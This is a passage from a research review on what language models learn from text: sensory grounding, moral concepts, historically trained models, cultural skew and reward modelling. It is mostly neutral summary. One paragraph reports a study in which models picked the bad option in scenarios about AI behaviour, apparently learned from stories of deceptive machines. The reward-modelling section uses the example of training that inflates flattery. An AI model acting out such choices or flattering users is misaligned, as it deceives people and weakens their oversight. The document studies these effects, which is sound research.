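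The correlations also compare only the order in which models and people rank the words. A model could rank a sting as worse than a quarrel, as people do, and still be wrong about whether it is twice or ten times as bad. The decision about the four scorpions depended on such a ratio.

GPT-3.5 predicted how good or bad people find things much better than it predicted how much they feel them inside their bodies (interoception). GPT-4 came close to people on both. Xu and colleagues point out that emotion may be tied to bodily states, so the emotional features are "non-sensory" only in that the questions about them didn't mention a sense.

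### What training on images adds

Learning from images seemed to help most with features related to sight. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each of the 18 features was associated with vision in the human ratings. This association accounted for about 70% of the variation across features in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The gains extended to touch, probably because people can both see and feel an object's shape.

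GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is only weak evidence that training on images helps, because the models differed in other ways too. In a comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short of human agreement on taste, and GPT-4 almost closed this gap. Pictures contain little information about taste, so something else must have helped. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text can apparently supply some of what images supply.

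### What comes to mind without a prompt

A model that can describe what people feel about something may still leave it out unless asked. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models a task that psychologists had earlier given to people. The models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as *justice*. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and associations between words. For *eviction*, "fear" would be an internal state and "landlord" might be a word association.

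For each noun, the researchers compared how often models and people gave each kind of answer. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with 236 abstract words, the correlations were 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. Larger models were not reliably better, and models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

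The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The figures of 0.97 and 0.91 measure how well one group of people agrees with another. Averaging over a group removes individual quirks, so a single person would agree less well with the group. The researchers averaged each model over ten runs, but this is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. The first experiment also compared the models' answers about English words with those of people who had seen the German originals. Even so, the gap is large, and it persisted in the second experiment. Using another language model to sort the answers doesn't seem to explain the gap, because sorting some of them by hand changed the average correlation by only about 0.014.

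The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues named the dimensions to rate. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality, touch and movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models did better. The researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked some of these dimensions. When they strengthened one of these features, the model mentioned more properties of that kind.

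So at least some of the knowledge is there, and a suitable question brings it out. This matters for a machine that acts on someone's behalf, because the person usually won't add a question about feelings to each request. An owner who asks for a plan to empty a flat may get one that covers notice periods but not the tenant's fear. The experiments didn't test planning, though, and what a model lists for an abstract noun may be a poor guide to what it takes into account when it makes a real plan.

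An earlier experiment shows a similar difference between using knowledge unprompted and using it on request. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, tested how much models knew about how words look and sound. They gave six text-trained models 50 sorted examples and asked them to sort new ones without telling them the rule, such as that all the words in one group rhymed. The models averaged between 45% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Lee and Lim avoided direct questions because a model could answer those from memorised facts, such as that *elephant* starts with E and that E is a vowel. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model that also handles images, did much better, and they couldn't explain why. The result describes older models and is now weak evidence about what current ones can do.

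### Why the studies reach different verdicts

The most favourable evidence comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave the text-trained model LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and asked for the word. Given 24 examples of the task, the model produced the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers also recorded the model's internal numbers as it processed each description, and used them to calculate how similar its representations of different concepts were. On a standard list of word pairs, these similarities correlated with people's ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method based on word statistics. The model's representations also corresponded closely to patterns of activity in people's brains.

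In another test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's similarities predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. That is better than the older methods, but the people had responded to pictures of particular objects, and the model had only descriptions.

These studies measure different things, so their results are compatible.

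| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu, Peng and colleagues | Ratings on a feature that the question names | Up to 0.93 on good and bad, much lower on movement |
| Chlapanis and colleagues, ratings | Ratings on 14 named features, averaged | 0.76 at best, people 0.89 |
| Chlapanis and colleagues, free answers | The kinds of property that come to mind | 0.37 at best, people 0.97 |
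| Xu, Zhang and colleagues | Which concepts are similar to which | 0.78 on word pairs |

Similarity is the easiest of these to learn from text. A model can place *burn* close to *scald* and far from *tickle* without knowing how much any of them hurts. Ratings of how much each one hurts test that knowledge directly. Free answers test whether the model uses it unprompted, and a model can fail that test for reasons unrelated to its senses, such as training that rewards it for sounding like a reference book.

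The studies also bear on Wentworth's hypothesis that different learners arrive at the same concepts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared LLaMA3-70B with 66 other models and found that the better a model was at the task, the more its concepts resembled LLaMA3-70B's. This somewhat supports the hypothesis, but the models learned from similar text. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that models can resemble one another while differing from people, so agreement between models doesn't prove that they have acquired human concepts.

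### A formal limit on learning from text

Some of what a speaker means is missing from the words. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a limit on how often any system could recover it, however much text the system had learned from. Let *M* be what the speaker means, *U* the words and *C* the context, which is everything else that the speaker and listener share. The uncertainty that remains once a system has read the words has two parts:

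H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first part remains even for a listener who knows the context, and is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The second part is what the context would have cleared up. If p is the probability that the system recovers the right meaning, then

p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1)

Here |M| is the number of possible meanings, and H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the system is right.

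For example, suppose a man texts a friend, "Can you take them?" Of five things he could mean, the words rule out all but his scorpions and his house keys, which are equally likely. That leaves one bit of uncertainty, for which the formula gives a ceiling of about 83% on accuracy. The real limit is 50%, because a system that has only the words must guess between the two. The friend knows that he is going into hospital and has already given her his keys, so she understands that he means the scorpions.

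Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on invented languages and two kinds of real data. The first was about 900,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers often drop a pronoun when it is obvious who they mean, and did so in 20% of these lines. Using the pronoun when it was there, and otherwise guessing "I", gave the right answer 85% of the time. Six models with up to 14 billion parameters did little better, and stayed below the theoretical ceiling of about 93%. The second came from a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three, and the models also stayed below the ceiling for that task.

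The theorem follows from its assumptions, but they don't fit the text that language models usually learn from. Cheng and Cotterell treat earlier conversation as part of the context, which the system can't see. Real models read whole books and long conversations. Given the complete script of a television series, a model could often tell from the previous lines who was meant. The theorem still applies if the entire script counts as the "words", but then the context has much less ambiguity left to resolve, and the ceiling is higher.

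The assumption that speaker and listener share a context also fits conversation better than published books. Authors write for strangers who can't see the setting, so they describe it. The limit probably matters most for text messages, subtitles and hurried notes.

The theorem concerns what a particular speaker meant on a particular occasion. Cheng and Cotterell infer that it also limits what a system can learn, because a system can't learn what it can't represent. If they mean general knowledge, that inference isn't justified. A reader who can't tell which pronoun is missing from one line can still learn how pronouns work from the 80% of lines that include them. A person given only that line would also have to guess. The machine that runs the household may have learned well what people generally want and still misread a short message, unless it also knows what has been going on in the house.

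### What a model learned from one child's camera

A recording from a child's point of view shows the physical surroundings that web text leaves out, but only those of one child. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used recordings from an Australian boy who wore a camera on his head for a few hours a week between the ages of six months and 25 months. They had 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking life, with transcripts of what people said to him. They trained a model to match each utterance with what the camera showed at the time.

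They then gave the model a word and four pictures from the boy's recordings, and it picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that words no longer went with the right scenes, the model did hardly better than guessing. The original model could also recognise some objects in pictures from outside the boy's home, with about 35% accuracy.

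The experiment shows that a small part of one child's experience is enough to ground some words in Harnad's sense, without any inborn knowledge of language. The words were mostly names of visible things, such as *ball* and *car*. A still picture doesn't show what *sorry* or *promise* means. The model also received written transcripts, so it didn't have to pick out words from speech as the boy did.

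Later work with more recordings gives reasons for caution. For the BabyView project, Bria Long and colleagues collected hundreds of hours of video from many children. Models trained on more of this video improved, but they still did worse than models trained on pictures that people had selected. Another analysis of such recordings found that adults fairly rarely name something while the child is looking at it. Children evidently learn from messier data than these models can use well. They can also reach for a ball, drop it and see what happens, while the model only receives the resulting video.

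### Common sense and what people leave unsaid

People rarely write down what everyone knows. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this *reporting bias* in 2013, and showed that text on the web mentions murdering more often than exhaling. A learner that assumed events happen as often as they are mentioned would rate murdering as more common than exhaling. Cheng and Cotterell build the same tendency into their model of conversation, in which speakers leave out what the context makes clear. Reporting bias may also explain why models trained on text capture so little about movement.

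Reporting bias also affects values, perhaps including moral concepts. A woman who leaves instructions for a house-sitter may be least likely to write down her strongest wishes. She will mention the plants, but not that she wants the house kept intact.

A good reader can correct for some of this. If a novelist mentions that a character held her breath, we can infer that she normally breathes. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested language models for this ability in 2020. The models were better than simple word counts at judging ordinary events that people seldom mention, but they overestimated how often very rare things happen. Those models were far smaller than today's. The correction works best where writers mention the exceptions, so it helps little with things nobody has needed to comment on.

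Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in 2022, in a passage that Chalmers quotes, that language models' common sense is only "skin deep". LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has since supported this view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, she has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through her eyes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model at the time. In later talks, he used a lower rate for the optic nerves and a larger body of text, and the two amounts of data were about equal.

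The amount of data alone is a poor guide to how much a learner can learn from it. Most of what reaches the eyes in one second is the same as in the second before. LeCun sees this repetition as an advantage, because it gives a learner regularities to discover. But children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of this visual data and still learn how objects behave. They can handle the objects, which suggests that the chance to act on things matters more than the amount of data.

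Models do better on written tests than LeCun's argument would suggest. PIQA, a test from 2020, involves choosing which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. People scored about 95% and the best model of the time 77%. By 2025, leading models did well overall on Global PIQA, a version in more than 100 languages and varieties, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with less written material. Physical objects behave the same way whatever the language, so the gap suggests that the models still depended heavily on what people had written, although some of it may come from a weaker grasp of those languages.

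Models had more trouble with video. IntPhys 2, another test from 2025, uses videos in which, for example, an object vanishes behind a screen. Most models performed close to chance at telling possible events from impossible ones, while people were nearly always right. That result describes the models of 2025 and doesn't show a lasting limit. The 2026 models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested came fairly close to people when rating how words relate to touch, shape and movement. But such ratings don't test whether a model can look at a tank and judge if the gap under the lid is wide enough for a scorpion to fit through.

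## What do models learn about values from wide reading, and whose lives does it record?

People's writing is full of judgements about other people. They complain about their neighbours, defend their friends and ask strangers online whether they behaved badly. A model that learns to predict such text gets practice at predicting moral verdicts before any developer tries to teach it right from wrong. Which verdicts it learns depends on whose writing the developers collected and which parts of it they kept.

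### Moral judgements without human labels

A base model, which has only been pretrained, is hard to question because it may continue a question instead of answering it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested whether base models can sort right from wrong without being shown any correct answers. It used Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that searches for the set of verdicts that fit together best according to the model.

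The method starts with a list of claims, for example that someone who fed a neighbour's dog expired meat did something clearly wrong. Each claim needs the label "true" or "false". In outline, a set of labels gets this score:

score = Σ log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

P is the probability the base model assigns to a label, given the other claims and their current labels. If those labels mark cruelty to animals as wrong, the model might give "true" a probability of 0.9 for the claim about the dog. That label would add −0.1 to the score, while "false" would add −2.3. The penalty applies to sets of labels that contradict each other, such as one label that ranks A above B and another that ranks B above A. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the search starts with a few random labels and changes them step by step. It keeps changes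 that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

Alizadeh and colleagues tried this on four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They used 2,024 everyday claims from Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdsourced moral judgements, and the labels matched the human verdicts at least 81% of the time for every model. When the researchers asked the base models directly, without the search, the smallest Llama model did only slightly better than chance. The commercial chat versions did better than that, but not as well as the base models with the search.

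Results on a second collection, ETHICS, depended on the kind of judgement. For everyday right and wrong, the search raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% and Mistral-7B's from 67% to 96%. For questions about duties and fairness, the smaller Llama model rose from about 58% to 80%. The "utilitarian" questions were the hardest, and both models reached only 60%. One asks which of two afternoons of hide and seek was more pleasant, the one when a little brother giggled or the one that tired him out enough for a nap. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The scores may also be low because these questions are about small differences in degree rather than right and wrong.

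Both collections were public for years before these models appeared, so the pretraining text may have included some of the questions with their answers, which could have helped the models. A set of labels can also be coherent without being moral. Sorting the claims by how pleasant they sound would be coherent, as would reversing every sensible verdict, like the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's work that pursues the opposite of what a person wants. The words "true" and "false" in the prompt probably steer the search away from that reversal. The high scores suggest that the search usually found something close to ordinary moral opinion, which the models must have learned from reading.

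The researchers also used the method to train a reward model without any human labels. It judged 71% to 75% of new claims correctly, almost as well as one trained on human labels. A language model trained to score highly on it then won 71.7% of comparisons with one trained on the human labels. Developers could therefore base rewards on what a model already represents, but any mistakes in it would carry over into the rewards.

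### Moral concepts inside the models

A model's correct verdicts don't show how it reached them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts in the models' internal numbers. They took their categories from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

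For each foundation, the researchers gave a model about 200 short scenarios and recorded its internal numbers at the last word. For care, for example, they averaged the numbers for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for a set of contrasting scenarios. This gave a direction in the model's internal space that should point towards care. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about care lay further along that direction than comparison texts.

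This worked for all five foundations in all seven base models, so pretraining alone was enough to produce the directions. But the separation was often slight. In the weakest cases, the direction would rank a random pair of texts correctly only a little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest separation was 0.71 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 69% if both sets of texts follow bell curves of equal width. Yu and colleagues also say the five directions support the view that morality has several separate parts. That support is limited because they chose scenarios to illustrate five categories and then looked for those five.

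When the researchers added a multiple of a direction to a model's internal numbers, its answers to a moral questionnaire changed. The more of the care direction they added, the more the model endorsed care, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The answers changed almost linearly with the amount added in 68 of 70 cases (five moral foundations in each of 14 models, half of them post-trained). The researchers could also split some directions into narrower features, such as one for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. Strengthening the ten most relevant features had at least as much effect as adding the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases.

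These concepts therefore help cause a model's answers. But the experiment tested only questionnaire answers, and Huang and colleagues found that questionnaires were a poor guide to the actions models chose. A more informative experiment would strengthen the care direction and test whether a model planning an eviction then takes the tenant's fear into account.

Post-training changed directions that already existed. It made care stand out much more in Llama-3.1-8B, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B.

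### Models that have read only old text

If models learn morality from what they read, a model trained on different texts should have different values. One way to test this is to train a new model only on text from before a certain date, as several groups have done. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1913 is not a good test because, as Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs*, no prompt fully removes what the model has learned about later events.

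Göttlich and his colleagues built the Ranke-4B model family in Zurich, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a similar project for Polish, gives its details. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* describes the largest of the three models. The table measures text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Parameters | Text | Latest date |
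| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | Before 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | End of 1930 |

There is little systematic evidence about these models' values. The Zurich group published sample answers in which the 1913 version of Ranke-4B favored hiring a man over an equally skilled woman. Developers choose such samples because they are striking, so the samples don't show how often the model would answer that way.

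The best evidence so far concerns Talkie. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned twelve moral questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. One question, from 1936, was whether a married woman should earn money if her husband can support her. Talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern model, completed each sentence with a verdict and a reason. On five of eight questions, Talkie's verdict agreed with the oldest Gallup poll. That is weak evidence of a match, since tossing a coin would do at least as well 36% of the time. The polls also began several years after Talkie's training text ends.

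Talkie's opinions did surprise people. The researchers asked 240 participants to predict the verdicts of one of the two models, and to rate, before and after, how much people valued kindness and honesty a century ago. At first, participants thought people had valued these things more then than now. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale among those who predicted Talkie's verdicts, but hardly changed among those who predicted GPT-5.5's. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the two models also differ in style and ability, which may have contributed.

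A smaller change in the training text can have a similar effect. When researchers trained existing models further on novels from a single decade, the models trained on 1950s novels portrayed women as leaders 8% of the time, compared with 22% for those trained on 2010s novels.

All three historical models were trained on far more text than any person could read, but that text contains only the range of opinion that people wrote down in their period. Campaigners for women's votes wrote a lot before 1913, so a model of that date could probably make their case if asked, but its default answer is more likely to reflect what most writers of the time took for granted.

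The text a model learns from is a selective record, even of its own period. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models represent the past, points out that writing records only a biased sample of what people did. Göttlich and colleagues describe an argument that the sample also depends on which archives survived, which languages dominate and what has been digitised. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's developers ended its training text at the close of 1930 because works up to then are free of copyright in the United States. To teach the model to hold a conversation, they used Victorian etiquette guides instead of modern chat data. Housemaids rarely wrote such guides, so Talkie learned its manners mostly from people who employed housemaids or wanted to.

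### Adding and removing kinds of text

Developers also select the text their models are trained on, and many remove insults and hate speech. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether this is wise. They trained models with a billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress by adjusting their internal numbers as they generated text. After this adjustment, a model trained on about 10% 4chan text was less toxic than one trained on clean text, and it lost less of its general ability.

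In this case, a broader record gave the models a clearer concept of toxicity but made their unadjusted behaviour worse. Their behaviour improved only when the researchers used that concept to push them away from toxicity. Someone with access to the same models could use it to push them towards toxicity. The result comes from small models and one kind of bad text, so it doesn't show that developers should stop filtering.

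Another experiment varied how the training text portrayed AI. Fiction and news contain many machines that deceive or attack people, and a model might learn from them how a machine is supposed to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with more or fewer such accounts. They then asked each model what it would do in situations where an AI could act well or badly. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Adding many invented documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI increased it. Post-training made the differences smaller but didn't remove them.

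The two experiments are compatible because the text plays a different role in each. Posts from 4chan show a model what abuse looks like, while stories about AIs show it how a character like itself behaves, which it can follow when it has to continue a story about itself. Breadth matters most for recognising abuse, since a model can't recognise what it has hardly ever seen. The model's own behaviour depends more on which examples are most common. A developer could therefore keep accounts of treacherous machines in the training text and add a larger number in which machines behave well. However, the models in the second experiment only picked among written options, so it remains uncertain how they would behave on real tasks.

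### Whose lives the text records

The web also leaves people out. More than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, are in English, the first language of about 5% of the world's population. About a quarter of the world's people are not online at all, so most of the text about them in a model's training data is written by others.

Psychologists call the best-studied populations WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers on an international values survey with those of people in dozens of countries. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. Yu and colleagues cite later studies suggesting that this skew can persist in models trained on many languages.

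More recent results are more mixed. In 2025, Meltem Aksoy gave four multilingual models a moral questionnaire in eight languages and found that the answers varied with the language and the model. Some models adapted to the language, while others showed biases that may come from their training text. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026), by Giuseppe Russo and colleagues, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models matched human judgements well where most people agreed, but much less well where people disagreed. Their explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. The ETHICS test used annotators recruited in the United States, Canada and Britain, and left out questions on which they disagreed. A model can therefore score highly on a test like this and still do poorly on questions that divide people.

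All such surveys are limited because a model may not have stable opinions to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation*, a 2025 paper by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that presenting the questions slightly differently could change which culture a model seemed closest to. A model that resembled a culture on some topics did not reliably resemble it on others. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models answer a political questionnaire differently when they don't have to pick one of the options.

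These findings cast doubt on any chart that places a model between, say, Sweden and Canada. There is still reason to expect a skew, because the training text is uneven. A better test is how well a model predicts the values of real people in different places, because those predictions can be checked.

### Predicting one person's values

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could predict a person's survey answers from that person's other answers. They used the World Values Survey, in which more than 93,000 people had answered up to 253 questions about religion, trust, family and similar topics. They rewrote each answer as a statement, such as "I rarely attend religious services". For each of 800 people, a model read up to 200 of the person's statements and then had to pick the statement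 that person would choose on each of 39 other questions.

The leading models at the time answered 55% to 65% of the questions correctly. The table gives results for the simpler version of the test, in which most questions had only two or three possible statements.

| Method | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 45% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 55% |
| GPT-4o, with age, income and other background | 60% |
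| GPT-4o, with 50 of the person's statements | 61% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's statements | 63% |
| Most common answer in the survey | 65% |
| Most common answer among the most similar people | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training on the survey | 75% |

GPT-4o, given 200 facts about a person, did worse than a method that ignored the person and always gave the most popular answer. Although it was trained on very wide reading, it was apparently wrong about which answers were popular around the world. After training on the survey, the small Llama model did better than GPT-4o, but hardly better than looking up what similar people had said. Looking up answers only works when other people have already answered the question, and nobody has surveyed the people most like the woman at sea about scorpions in a spare room.

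Accuracy also depended on where people lived. Before its extra training, Llama-3.1-8B was best at predicting people from Oceania. Average accuracy sometimes hid differences between groups. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B were both right 63.7% of the time, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied about one and a half times as much between groups such as rich and poor. Jiang and colleagues measured this skew without asking the models for their own opinions.

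The test used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A richer record of the person also seems to help. Later in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a social survey as each of them. It matched their answers about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were. A low score in such a test is therefore partly due to people changing their minds or answering carelessly. Both studies used familiar survey questions, whose answers are much easier to predict than people's views on an outcome that nobody has considered.

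### What post-training can remove

A model that serves many people needs to be able to adopt values other than its usual ones. If a user mentions that she is vegan, for example, the model should stop suggesting chicken. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model to favour one perspective makes it worse at adopting the opposite one.

One reason to expect this is that the standard training objective exaggerates small differences. In theory, training with human feedback ends with these probabilities:

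π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(β r(x,y))

Here π_base(y|x) is how likely the model was to give answer y to question x before this training, r is the reward for the answer, and β is how strongly the training favors answers with higher rewards. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and one gets 0.1 more reward because slightly more raters preferred it. With β at 10, the model gives that answer 73% of the time. With β at 50, it does so 99% of the time, although the raters are as divided as before.

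The experiment used everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a holiday in detail or leave it open. The questions covered six cultural contrasts, including individual choice against loyalty to the group. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side of one contrast at a time. They kept all the questions about work and family, and a third of the others, for testing. To measure how well a model could take up different perspectives, they told it to answer from one side and then from the other. The model succeeded on a question only if it followed both instructions.

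All three models did this well at first. As training continued, they chose the favoured side on nearly every new question when given no instructions, even on topics left out of the training. They also got worse at following instructions to take the other side. By the end, Llama-3.1 succeeded on almost none of the questions. It failed mostly because it could no longer match answers to perspectives. In only a small share of the failures could it match them but did not comply.

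The knowledge was probably still there in some form. Some versions could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from a list, though further training weakened this ability too. Dierking and colleagues then gave the final Llama models a little extra training in matching answers to perspectives. Their success rate on new questions rose to over 90%, while their default answers stayed mostly the same. Such a large gain from so little training would be surprising if the earlier training had erased the knowledge. However, the extra training used prompts worded much like those in the test, so it may also have taught the models how to do the test.

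The near-zero result also has a weakness. The researchers measured each choice by comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B, but three of the twelve Llama versions gave almost no probability to either letter by the end. For those versions, the comparison may be a poor measure of what the model would have answered.

Developers of commercial models don't usually train them in such a one-sided way, so the experiment shows what such training can do but doesn't measure how much current assistants have lost. Dierking and colleagues cite earlier work by Taylor Sorensen and others, who found that released models were harder to steer than the base models they came from. The loss therefore seems to occur in practice, though we don't know how large it is.

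Developers could also set how often each perspective should appear in a model's answers. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for departing from a chosen mix, and prove that this changes only how often the model takes each perspective, not how it answers within one. If ordinary training would produce a 99-to-1 split and the target is an even one, a penalty that weights the two splits equally would leave the less favoured view with about 9% of the answers. In two small trials, the method moved a model's answers closer to the target on one cultural contrast while the model learned to favour one side of another. Someone still has to choose the target, and a survey of web text would be a poor basis for that choice.

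## How far does human feedback carry beyond the cases it covers?

Developers rely largely on human raters to decide how an assistant should behave, but raters can judge answers to only a small sample of the requests it will receive. A reward model is trained on those judgements to predict how raters would judge other answers. Its accuracy depends mostly on which differences between answers the raters got to judge.

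### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe how developers usually fit a reward model. When a rater compares two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a question x, the developers assume that each answer has a reward r, which nobody can observe directly, and that the rater picks y₁ with this probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

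This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If the rewards are 2 and 1, the first answer wins 73% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

The reward model is often itself a language model, altered to produce one score for each answer. For every recorded comparison, the developers use the formula to calculate the probability of the rater's choice from the current scores. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to raise the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. If 73 of 100 raters preferred y₁, the best fit is a score difference of log(73/27), or about 1. If all 100 preferred it, the fit would keep improving as the difference grew, so Song and colleagues assume that rewards have a maximum size.

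The formula treats the raters as one person with consistent tastes. It can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a bitter disagreement. If 73 raters slightly preferred a condolence letter with a joke in it and 27 found the joke unforgivable, that letter would get the higher reward.

### Which comparisons provide information

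The simplest case is a linear reward, in which the reward of an answer is a weighted sum of its features:

r = w₁ × politeness + w₂ × cruelty + w₃ × loyalty to a friend + …

Suppose the developers can measure the features and want to estimate the weights. If two answers are equally cruel, the cruelty terms cancel and the comparison gives no information about w₂. The error in a weight therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n counts only the comparisons in which the answers differ in that feature.

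| Feature | Comparisons that differ in it | Approximate error in its weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politeness | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Cruelty | 10 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty to a friend | 0 | No limit |

Another million comparisons about politeness would not change the second or third row.

These figures leave out constants, which can be large. If two answers differ by one unit in a single feature, and a share p of raters prefers the first, the typical error is 1/√(np(1 − p)). That is 2/√n when the vote is evenly split, and about 10/√n when 99% of raters reject the crueller answer. Near-unanimous votes therefore make it clear that people dislike cruelty, but they provide little information about how strongly people dislike it.

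Features that always occur together cause another problem, a case of the identifiability problem from inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose every polite answer the raters saw was also kind, and every rude one unkind. Their choices might show that politeness and kindness together are worth 3 points, but politeness could be worth all 3 and kindness nothing, or the reverse. More comparisons of the same sort would refine the estimate of the total without showing how to divide it between the two.

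The reward model will give a score to every answer, including those that involve loyalty. Those scores may be good, because the model learned about loyalty in pretraining, but the raters' choices provide no check on them.

### When training moves a model away from the rated answers

Raters usually compare answers that the original model tends to give, while the trained model gives different ones. The *concentrability coefficient* measures the worst mismatch:

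C = max π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to question x, and μ(y|x) is the probability of y in the source that supplied the raters' answers. The maximum is over all questions and answers. If the reward model's squared error averages e on the source's answers, it averages at most C × e on the trained model's answers. Suppose one in 10,000 of the source's answers is flattering, the reward model overrates flattery, and training raises the share to one in ten. C is then at least 1,000, so an average squared error of 0.001 on the source's answers allows an average of 1 on the trained model's. If the trained model gives an answer that the source never produces, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

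Song and colleagues use this ratio to compare two ways of training. Offline methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) train the language model directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model. Online methods repeatedly sample new answers from the model as it changes and score them with a reward model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail unless C is bounded for every model that training could produce. Online training needs such a bound only for models that stay close to the original.

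The new samples help because they can be used to measure how far the model has drifted. The usual measure, the KL divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the changed model's answers, where π_ref is the original model. An offline method never samples those answers, so it can make an unrated answer far more probable without any penalty. Song and colleagues added new samples to DPO to control the drift, and their hybrid method did better than DPO at summarising texts and on general tests of conversation.

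In this analysis, the online data keep the model near the answers that the raters covered, but they don't extend that coverage because they contain no new human judgements. The control is also looser than it sounds. The KL divergence is an average, so the rise in flattery from one answer in 10,000 to one in ten could add as little as 0.6 to it. Developers would have to show the new answers to raters to learn whether people want the flattery.

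A model trained on a limited set of rated answers can learn to give better answers than any in the set. Raters who prefer a slightly rude answer to a very rude one provide some information about a polite answer they never saw. Song and colleagues show that training can make both answers in a rated pair less probable and a better, unrated answer more probable, if the model generalises over suitable features. Without such generalisation, direct preference optimisation (DPO) can make bad answers more probable.

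### Values or surface features

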